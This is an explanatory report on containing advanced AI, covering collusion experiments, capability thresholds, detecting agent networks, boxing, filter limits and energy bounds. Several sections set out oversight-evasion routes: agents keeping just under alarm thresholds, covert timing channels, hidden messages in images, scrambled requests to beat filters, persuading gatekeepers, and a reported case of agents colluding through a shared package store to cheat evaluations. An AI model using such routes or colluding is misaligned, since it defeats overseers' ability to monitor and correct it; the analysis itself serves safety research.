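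These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, but language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. They told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents' prices still settled above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected how far above that level the prices settled.

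Models also differ in how readily they cooperate. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a game in which an agent could give some of its resources to another, which would receive twice the amount given. The most successful agents in each generation passed on their strategies to the next. Over ten generations, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, while groups running GPT-4o did not. A coalition of mixed models might therefore be less stable than the one in July 2026, though the experiment didn't test this directly, because each group used a single model.

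All three experiments used models that are now old, in games much simpler than escaping supervision. None of the agents had to deceive an overseer, and none could inspect its partner's code as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But the pricing studies show a limit to what isolation can achieve. The sellers coordinated through the prices themselves, which they had to see to do their jobs, so blocking every message between them would not have stopped the collusion.

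## How each form would be noticed

People have to notice that a system exists before they can isolate it or shut it down. A company that trains an unusually capable model has a good chance of noticing, because it holds the model and its training records. A network of AI systems may have no developer to test it as a whole, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival.

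### Testing one model

Developers test their models for specific dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers also name in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards.

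These tests cover only the dangers people have thought of, and ordinary benchmarks become less informative as models improve. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and a superintelligence would score about the same as a good chatbot.

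Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to fill the role companies and governments expected of them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects models to get better at recognising tests and today's main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable.

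### Counting the training compute

Some laws treat the amount of computing used in training as a warning sign. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and includes later rounds of training in the total. Training compute can be estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, a model trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens reaches the EU threshold at about 83 billion parameters and the California threshold at about 830 billion.

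A threshold on training compute is easy to apply because the developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, and nobody has to predict what the model will be able to do. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to a model's abilities.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that post notes that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Even so, California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and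 probably catches more of them.

Lowering a threshold helps only for a while. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. After two years, the developer needs only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover many weaker ones from less efficient developers.

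Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume better abilities come from larger training runs, even as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they run. A training threshold excludes the computing used for this reasoning.

### What only insiders know

Some of the best evidence stays inside a company unless someone there shares it. Kaplan's post included results for three models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Such disclosures matter most for a self-improving system, because it could go through several generations before the company released one.

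Insiders can overlook signs too, as when OpenAI overlooked the notes its agents left each other before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes Kaplan's suggestion to place outside evaluators within the companies, where they could study models before release. The public would then depend less on what each company chose to publish.

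### A network below every threshold

A network can form without triggering any of the three signals. Suppose 30 companies each train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.5 × 10^26, which exceeds both thresholds, but neither law adds up compute across different developers. Each company's tests show a harmless specialist, and no employee has seen the models working together.

Such tests miss the group's surplus, which is what the network can do minus what its best member can do:

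Surplus on a task = network's score − best member's score

The table gives invented scores out of 100 for the four agents that produced the financial report. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any system that scores at least 60 on the complete report.

| Task | Coordinator | Searcher | Document reader | Analyst | Network | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the filings | 40 | 85 | 30 | 35 | 85 | 0 |
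| Extract the figures | 35 | 25 | 90 | 45 | 88 | −2 |
| Work out the trends | 30 | 15 | 40 | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Produce the complete report | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 75 | +50 |

On the complete report, the network scores 75 and every agent scores well below 60. On the separate steps, the surplus is close to zero, so a tester who checked only those steps would find nothing unusual. A surplus can also be clearly negative, as it was when Kim and colleagues had teams plan in *Minecraft*.

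For a fair comparison, the best member should get as much computing power as the whole network. In the experiments by Zarov and colleagues, testing one agent with a large computing budget would have revealed most of what their organisation of agents could do.

The size of a network's surplus over its members is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A surplus of 50 points on one test may therefore be a smaller advance than a surplus of 20 points on another. It is safer to check whether the network reaches a threshold that none of its members reaches alone.

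It is also hard to know which groups to test. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups of two or more, and a network may have thousands of agents, so testers have to find the groups that are working together. This is much easier with many copies of one model, because a single operator has the records and can test the copies as a team.

### Signs of a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. They would also track how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

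The last column of the table shows who would probably hold the data in a network without a central market.

| Sign | Data needed | Likely holders |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that only the group can solve | Results for the group and for each member on the same tasks | Customers for the group; each owner for its own agents |
| New combinations that yield new abilities | Dated records of which agents worked together and what they achieved | Marketplaces and coordinators, each for its own jobs |
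| Stable, densely connected clusters | Who exchanged messages or payments with whom, how much and for how long | Cloud and payment companies, each for its own customers |

Suppose that in a network of 1,000 agents, about 1% of the possible pairs (5,000 of 499,500) exchange messages in a typical week. A group of 20 agents in which 79% of the pairs (150 of 190) do so would stand out clearly. But if four cloud companies each host five of those 20 agents and record only the messages among the agents they host, they can observe just 40 of the 190 pairs. Even with complete records, investigators would need to check what the group could do, because one company's ordinary accounting agents might produce the same pattern.

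The records also have to identify each agent. Owners can delete an agent and restart it, or copy it, so a cluster that has existed for months may look like a series of unrelated ones. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and they want tamper-proof logs of instructions and tool use as well as results. Their proposal is for supervised markets, and agents that trade elsewhere would leave no such records.

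Capable agents might learn to stay below an alarm's threshold. If the alarm went off at 1,000 transactions an hour, a group could keep to 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend hidden triggers that change over time, just as auditors don't tell a company exactly what they will check. They also suggest tracking trends, because a network might gradually develop general intelligence.

The same records could expose a coalition, for example if supposedly independent agents passed money in circles or changed their prices together. They would be less useful for detecting copies outside any operator's control, because those copies have no owner to register them. The first sign of such copies might be unexplained activity on someone's computers.

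### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would catch some of what compute thresholds miss. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the T tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then:

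Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is close to 2.

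Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

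A perplexity threshold has an advantage over a compute threshold because a more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity even if the amount of computing stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who, for this reason, considers perplexity a much better basis for a threshold than computing power alone.

The published figures also revealed a sharp change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A faster self-improvement loop could cause this, but so could better data or larger models. The acceleration began around February, and the public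 learned of it in late November.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that loss doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of the post, lists these examples, with capability measured on Anthropic's own index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
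| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning.

Companies could also change a model's perplexity without changing what it can do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on normal text is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might need access to the training data and methods to find subtler ones.

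Even honest figures are hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 130 has a loss of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test.

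Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In rare cases, such training had rewarded OpenAI's agents for the unauthorised communication that preceded the July incident.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same applied to the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies under a cap would have more reason to improve the later stages of training.

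Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the wait to find better pretraining methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused improvements could leak, or cause a sudden jump once the limit was lifted. They still favour the proposal, because it would slow progress and companies could add further restrictions later.

### Could a limit on models bind a network?

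Perplexity describes one model's weights, so a network's owners can add agents, give them better tools or find a better coordinator without changing any model's perplexity. In the invented example, all four agents could meet the limit and the network could still score 75. This is an inference from how the measure works, not a published finding. It applies equally to training compute and to any other test of one model at a time.

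Such a limit would still hold a network back somewhat, because weaker members make more mistakes, which add up over a long chain of work. But better organisation can make up for this. In the earlier example of buying supplies in six steps, agents that succeed at 80% of steps would complete the whole chain 71% of the time with the checker and one retry per step, which is more often than agents that succeed at 90% of steps managed without a checker.

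According to oaoage, Kaplan also wants companies to track how well AI can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A company can measure the speed-up across all its agents, so the figure would rise if the agents were better organised, even if no model had changed. This could reveal a capable group inside one company. Someone would have to combine records that are now kept separately to do the same for a network with thousands of owners.

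## Isolating a system from the world

The most direct way to contain a powerful AI is to put it in a box, such as a computer in a locked room with no network connection and no machinery to operate. A box that let nothing out would make the AI useless, so most proposals leave one opening. An oracle is a boxed AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied ways to control an oracle and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

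### What an oracle can do with answers

Every output that makes an isolated system useful is also a way for it to affect the world. If a hospital asks an oracle for a drug to cure a rare disease, the oracle might describe a molecule, which a laboratory then makes and doctors give to patients. The oracle has stayed isolated, but it has determined what went into the patients' blood. The hospital could avoid this risk by ignoring the answer, but then the oracle would be no use to it.

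The people who read the answers are part of this channel. An oracle could try to escape by charming, bribing or blackmailing them, or by giving advice that makes its release more likely months later. Yudkowsky tested this in role-plays, playing the AI while another person played its gatekeeper. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that he persuaded gatekeepers to let the AI out although they had a financial reason to refuse, and that others later replicated the result. Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, so outsiders can't study the arguments that worked. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than a human player.

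Babcock and colleagues conclude that, beyond some level of intelligence, people should not talk to an untrusted AI. Beyond a higher level, they should handle even its log files with great care. A picture can be risky too, because the AI could hide a message in it, or code that exploits a flaw in the software that displays it.

Yampolskiy proposed in 2012 that an AI should answer only yes or no. At one answer a second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years, so the system could not escape that way. But a 10-kilobyte program would take only 80,000 answers, or about 22 hours. Limiting answers to yes or no also does little against bad advice, since a single wrong answer could be disastrous if the question was whether a reactor was safe to start.

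An operator can also add a filter, a program that checks each incoming question and outgoing answer. Filters have to run quickly and use little computing power, while the model behind them may reason at length. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) links many successful attacks on AI safeguards to this imbalance. If someone scrambles a forbidden request so that unscrambling it takes a minute of computing, a filter limited to one second can't read it, but a model that works for an hour can.

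*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering either a model's inputs or its outputs can be computationally intractable. A filter could block everything it can't read, but that would also block some harmless requests.

### Why no program can recognise all harmful programs

An ideal filter would work out in advance whether a program's actions would hurt anyone. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no filter can do this for every program. The proof also appeared in their 2016 preprint of the same title.

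It builds on the halting problem. Some programs eventually finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine which will happen for every program and input. If such a program existed, called Halt, a programmer could write a second program that reads any program's code and uses Halt to check whether that program would finish when given its own code as input. The second program would run forever if Halt outputs yes and stop if Halt outputs no. When given its own code, the second program would therefore finish only if Halt's output is that it will not, so Halt must be wrong about at least one program.

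Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm in five steps:

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always reaches an answer. It returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm people, and FALSE if it would not. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It runs T on I, and then it does something harmful.
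4. HaltHarm reaches the second instruction only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T finishes. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So the checker can't exist.

For example, T might go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To decide whether HaltHarm was dangerous, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved for more than 250 years.

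Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that the system could run any program on any input and that at least one of its possible actions would harm people. Under these assumptions, no single procedure can decide correctly in every case whether to let the system act.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, compares this to mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that an entire operating system works as specified.

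Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that an AI restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. CSER's logic is right, but today's agents write and run new code as part of their ordinary work, so restricting them in this way would make them less useful.

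A cautious gatekeeper can also avoid the problem. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Doing both is impossible to guarantee, but a gatekeeper that only had to prevent harm could refuse everything. A more useful gatekeeper might spend an hour looking for a proof that an action is safe, and refuse the action if it found none. It would turn down some harmless actions, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as its definition of harm was right. It would refuse the HaltHarm program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, but nobody needs to run that program.

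*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a gatekeeper program that checks each of a model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a safe dummy output. This works for any model that is certain to finish running, and a language model is certain to finish if its operator limits the length of its answers. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing the gatekeeper. A program can easily check that a probability lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every dangerous drug.

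Physical isolation does not depend on predicting what a program will do. A computer with no network connection can't send an email, whatever program it runs. The proof relies on isolation in its second step, where T can do no harm because nothing connects it to the outside. Alfonseca and colleagues also begin by imagining that people have contained a superintelligence perfectly and want to know whether they can safely release it. Their theorem is therefore about when to release a system, and it does not show that isolation would fail.

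The 2021 article adds the qualification, absent from the preprint, that programmers often deal with unsolvable problems by accepting approximate answers. In the best case, they could make a harm-checker's error rate as small as they liked, but never zero. Whether that would be good enough depends on how much damage one error could do.

### Checking a system that changes

A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so checking it is possible in principle. But even 1,000 bytes of memory can be in about 10^2408 different states, too many to check one by one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no method of checking a general AI can be free of errors, cover every case and finish in a reasonable time. Of these three requirements, the cautious gatekeeper gives up covering every case.

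Self-improvement adds another difficulty, because no general procedure can tell whether the next version of a system will still be safe, even if people have verified the current one. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of a system that has passed every test so far but would fail the next one. When the testers add that test, the system changes to pass it but would then fail the one after. This happens at every stage, so the system is never safe even though it has passed every test it was given. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't expect this to happen by accident, but the example shows that passing more and more tests doesn't prove that a system is safe.

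The operator can pause the system after each change and check it again, but this takes time. If the system keeps running during the check, an unverified version runs until the check is finished. The table shows what Gumbau Mezquita thinks an operator gives up with each of five common methods.

| Method | How it works | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | A simple monitor blocks actions that break fixed rules | Decisions too complex for the rules to describe |
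| Proof-carrying code | The AI has to prove that an action is safe before taking it | Safe actions whose proofs are too complex |
| Limited planning | The AI plans only a set number of steps ahead | Long-term strategy |
| Boxing | The AI has no outside network and no machinery | Most ways of acting on the world |
| Supervision by another AI | A system at least as capable checks the first one | None of the AI's abilities, but the supervisor also needs checking |

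Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no AI can be both general and certain to stay safe. This worst-case result covers all possible changes to the system, but a developer needs evidence about only one change at a time and can reject any that is too hard to check. Checking changes this way suits a single self-improving system with one operator who accepts the delay.

### How the number of channels grows

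To keep several agents apart, an operator has to close the channels between them as well as those to the outside. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could communicate, which is 719,400 pairs for 1,200 agents. If all traffic has to pass through one monitored hub, the operator has only 1,200 links to watch.

Suppose the barrier between any two agents has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, independently of the others.

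| Agents | Possible pairs | Links through a hub | Chance of at least one faulty barrier between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 1,200 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 10,000 | Almost 100% |

A barrier that is almost perfect for ten agents will probably fail somewhere among 1,200. If each agent were linked only to a hub, and each link had the same one-in-a-million chance of bypassing the monitor, the risk for 1,200 agents would be only 0.12%. But a fault in the hub could connect all of them at once.

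Agents with no direct link can also communicate through a shared service if one can change something that another can observe. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 through a store of software packages, which SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* identifies as a shared copy of a program called JFrog Artifactory. The store was in effect an unmonitored hub that could connect all 719,400 pairs of agents with 1,200 links, one for each agent.

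An operator can look for such channels by listing every shared service and recording which agents can write to it and which can read from it. Giving each agent its own read-only copy of a service stops agents from leaving messages for each other in it, but some channels are harder to find. One agent could signal a one by flooding a service with requests for a second and a zero by leaving it alone for a second, and another agent could read the message from the delays. At one bit a second, a 100-character message would take about 13 minutes.

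A company that runs many copies of one model can send all their traffic through a hub, because it controls every machine. If the members of a coalition belong to different companies, those companies would have to agree on a shared hub. In an open agent network, nobody has the authority to require one. Isolation has already failed for any copies that no operator controls.

### DeepMind's sandbox for a network

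Tomašev and colleagues propose building a market for agents inside a sandbox and giving each agent its own sandbox within it. In the example of the $5 financial report, the searcher would get company filings through an approved gateway instead of browsing the web freely. The analyst would run its code in its own sandbox and could deal with the other agents only after passing local safety checks. A person would check any output that affected the outside world, such as a payment or an email, before it left the market.

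The market would also have internal walls. Agents that run code might be in one section and agents that handle data in another, with a slow, monitored gateway between them. If an operator divided 1,200 agents into 12 equal sections, only 59,400 pairs of agents could communicate directly, and the other 660,000 pairs would have to use a gateway.

Every agent, including those that other agents create, would need an identity tied to its owner before it could enter, so an owner could not avoid responsibility by having one agent launch another. For risky jobs, an agent would have to put down a deposit and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

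Automatic halts, or circuit breakers, would respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or a group taking over much of the computing power. They might first charge more per transaction or limit how often certain agents could act. In a serious case, the market would pause all non-essential activity until someone had explained the anomaly. Capability caps would quarantine agents and limit their computing power if they began creating new agents very quickly or their scores on standard tests jumped. In an emergency, the system could switch off the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

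The design combines several layers of protection, on the assumption that no single layer is enough and that they will mostly fail for different reasons. If four layers each missed 10% of dangerous actions independently, only 0.01% would get past all four. But if there were also a 1% chance that someone had taken over the central system that runs every layer, the overall risk would be about 1%, a hundred times higher. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture this central infrastructure and turn it into a weapon.

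### Is a network easier to govern than one mind?

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights, but overseers can record messages and payments between agents and set the rules of the market. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) states instead that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, but doesn't give a detailed argument for this.

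The case for the network compares a market with many safeguards to a single mind with none, but a developer could put a single AI behind the same gateways, human checks and automatic halts, and would have fewer channels to watch. The network's real advantage is that it does part of its thinking in messages between agents, which people can inspect. This advantage shrinks if the agents hide information in those messages, and each agent is still as opaque as any other model.

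The design also shares the oracle's weakness, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, and every channel that lets it do so is also a possible way out. They warn that a capable system might manipulate the human reviewers or send them more work than they could handle.

If 1,200 agents each proposed one outside action every ten minutes, reviewers would receive 7,200 an hour. At two minutes each, the market would need 240 reviewers on duty at all times. If a program approved 99% of the actions by itself, three reviewers could handle the rest, but safety would then depend mostly on the program. It would have to run fast and use little compute, so more capable agents might be able to fool it.

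Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures do not exist yet, and they doubt that strict containment of an individual agent is fully achievable. Companies already run connected agents on the open internet. A developer can build a box for a single model before training it, but thousands of owners would have to move agents they already use into the sandbox, where the agents would have less outside access and have to wait for approval.

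Owners would also have a financial reason to stay out. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers may choose a competitor without them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more, and they want international rules so that unsafe agents can't move to places with looser ones. They suggest starting with small markets for narrow, well-defined tasks. Such markets could test the design but would not contain agents already working outside them.

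## How much hardware and energy it needs

Even an AI running outside every sandbox needs computers and electricity. A superintelligence might need more power than anyone could supply, in which case it couldn't run and wouldn't need to be contained. If enough power were available, it might still use so much that nobody could hide the site.

### How many brains fit in a data centre

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough to match what the brain does. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. The range is wide because researchers disagree about what counts as an operation in a brain. Sharma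 (2026) explains in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that counting only signals between neurons gives a low figure, and that including slower processes in and around the cells raises it by orders of magnitude.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. That matches Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain, but takes 35 times the power. If cooling, networking and the rest of the server double the power needed per chip to 1.4 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site can run about 714,000 chips. In the table, a brain-equivalent is enough hardware to do as many operations a second as one brain.

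| Operations a second to match a brain | Power per brain-equivalent | Brain-equivalents on a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 14 watts | 71 million |
| 10^15 | 1.4 kilowatts | 714,000 |
| 10^17 | 140 kilowatts | 7,100 |
| 10^21 | 1.4 gigawatts | 0.7 |

If the lowest figure is right, AI hardware already uses less energy than a brain for the same arithmetic, but if the highest is right, the whole site could not match one person's brain.

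Newer chips change the result much less than the choice of brain estimate does. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of a Memphis data centre, describes a cluster of 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips that draws about 210 megawatts. Each chip, with its share of the server, uses 1.9 kilowatts and does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Across the whole site, an H100's worth of computing takes about 850 watts before cooling. If cooling adds 20% to 40%, the central figure for a one-gigawatt site rises from 714,000 brain-equivalents to between 840,000 and 980,000.

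### What the count of operations leaves out

A computer that matched the brain's arithmetic would still need the right software to match its abilities. Carlsmith notes that this software may be very hard to create. Developers create such software by training it, which takes far more computing than running it afterwards. ResNet-152, a program that recognises images, needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, while its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

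The computer also has to store information and move it to where the arithmetic happens. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every connection, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

Counting only operations can badly underestimate the growth in what AI hardware can do. According to Sharma, Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, does no more operations per joule at its peak than the 2024 chip it replaces, but its memory is almost three times as fast, so a full rack of Rubin chips should waste less energy on moving data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

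The computation today's AI uses doesn't correspond to a single level of human ability either. A model with a trillion parameters that generates 50 tokens a second does about 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. AI has proved theorems that specialists had been unable to prove for decades, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed to finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

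### The physical minimum

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

An H100 uses 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, about 240 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But one operation on numbers of several digits erases many bits. If it erased 1,000, the H100 would use about 240,000 times the limit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that leading chips double their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years. At that rate, closing such a gap would take almost 50 years, so Landauer's limit is no obstacle to AI in the near future.

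Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) explain in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that the limit applies only to computers that reuse their memory. A computer with a supply of blank memory could, in principle, compute in reversible steps that erase nothing and release almost no heat, but preparing the blank memory takes energy somewhere else.

Landauer's limit also helps to estimate how much computing the brain does. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. One of Carlsmith's methods uses a ceiling of this kind, and he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computing than that.

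### The claim that there is not enough power

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that a superintelligence is very unlikely on current kinds of computer because of the energy it would need. Chips are orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than brains, and a superintelligence would have to surpass a large population, not just one person. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that it would probably need far more energy than a highly industrialised country has available.

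We can check this against the bar that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. An AI that did the work of 50,000 experts in a tenth of the time would need the equivalent of 500,000 brains. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, it would need 700 megawatts, which several sites already have. At 10^17, it would need 70 gigawatts, more than three times the combined capacity of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. At 10^21, it would need 700 terawatts, about 35 times the world's total energy use. The objection holds if matching a brain takes far more computing than Carlsmith thinks likely, and if AI can't use a method that needs less computing than the brain's.

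The physicist Lawrence Krauss similarly wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of one human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that chips would take about 120 years to become as efficient as the brain. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, converted the power figure into computing speed. The average computer at the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, which is more than most estimates of the brain's computing speed.

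By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 does the same job with 700 watts, about 14 billion times less than Krauss's figure. The lower estimate of the brain's computing power accounts for a factor of 400,000, and more efficient hardware accounts for a factor of about 36,000. Most of the hardware factor was available in 2015 or soon after, since Sandberg cites a graphics chip that was already about 600 times as efficient as the average computer.

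More importantly, Sandberg argues that an AI does not have to work like a brain. Even simulations of a single neuron need very different amounts of computation. One detailed model takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simpler one takes 13 and may reproduce the behaviour well enough. The reduction can be far larger when software does a task without simulating neurons. For example, sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer a few microseconds.

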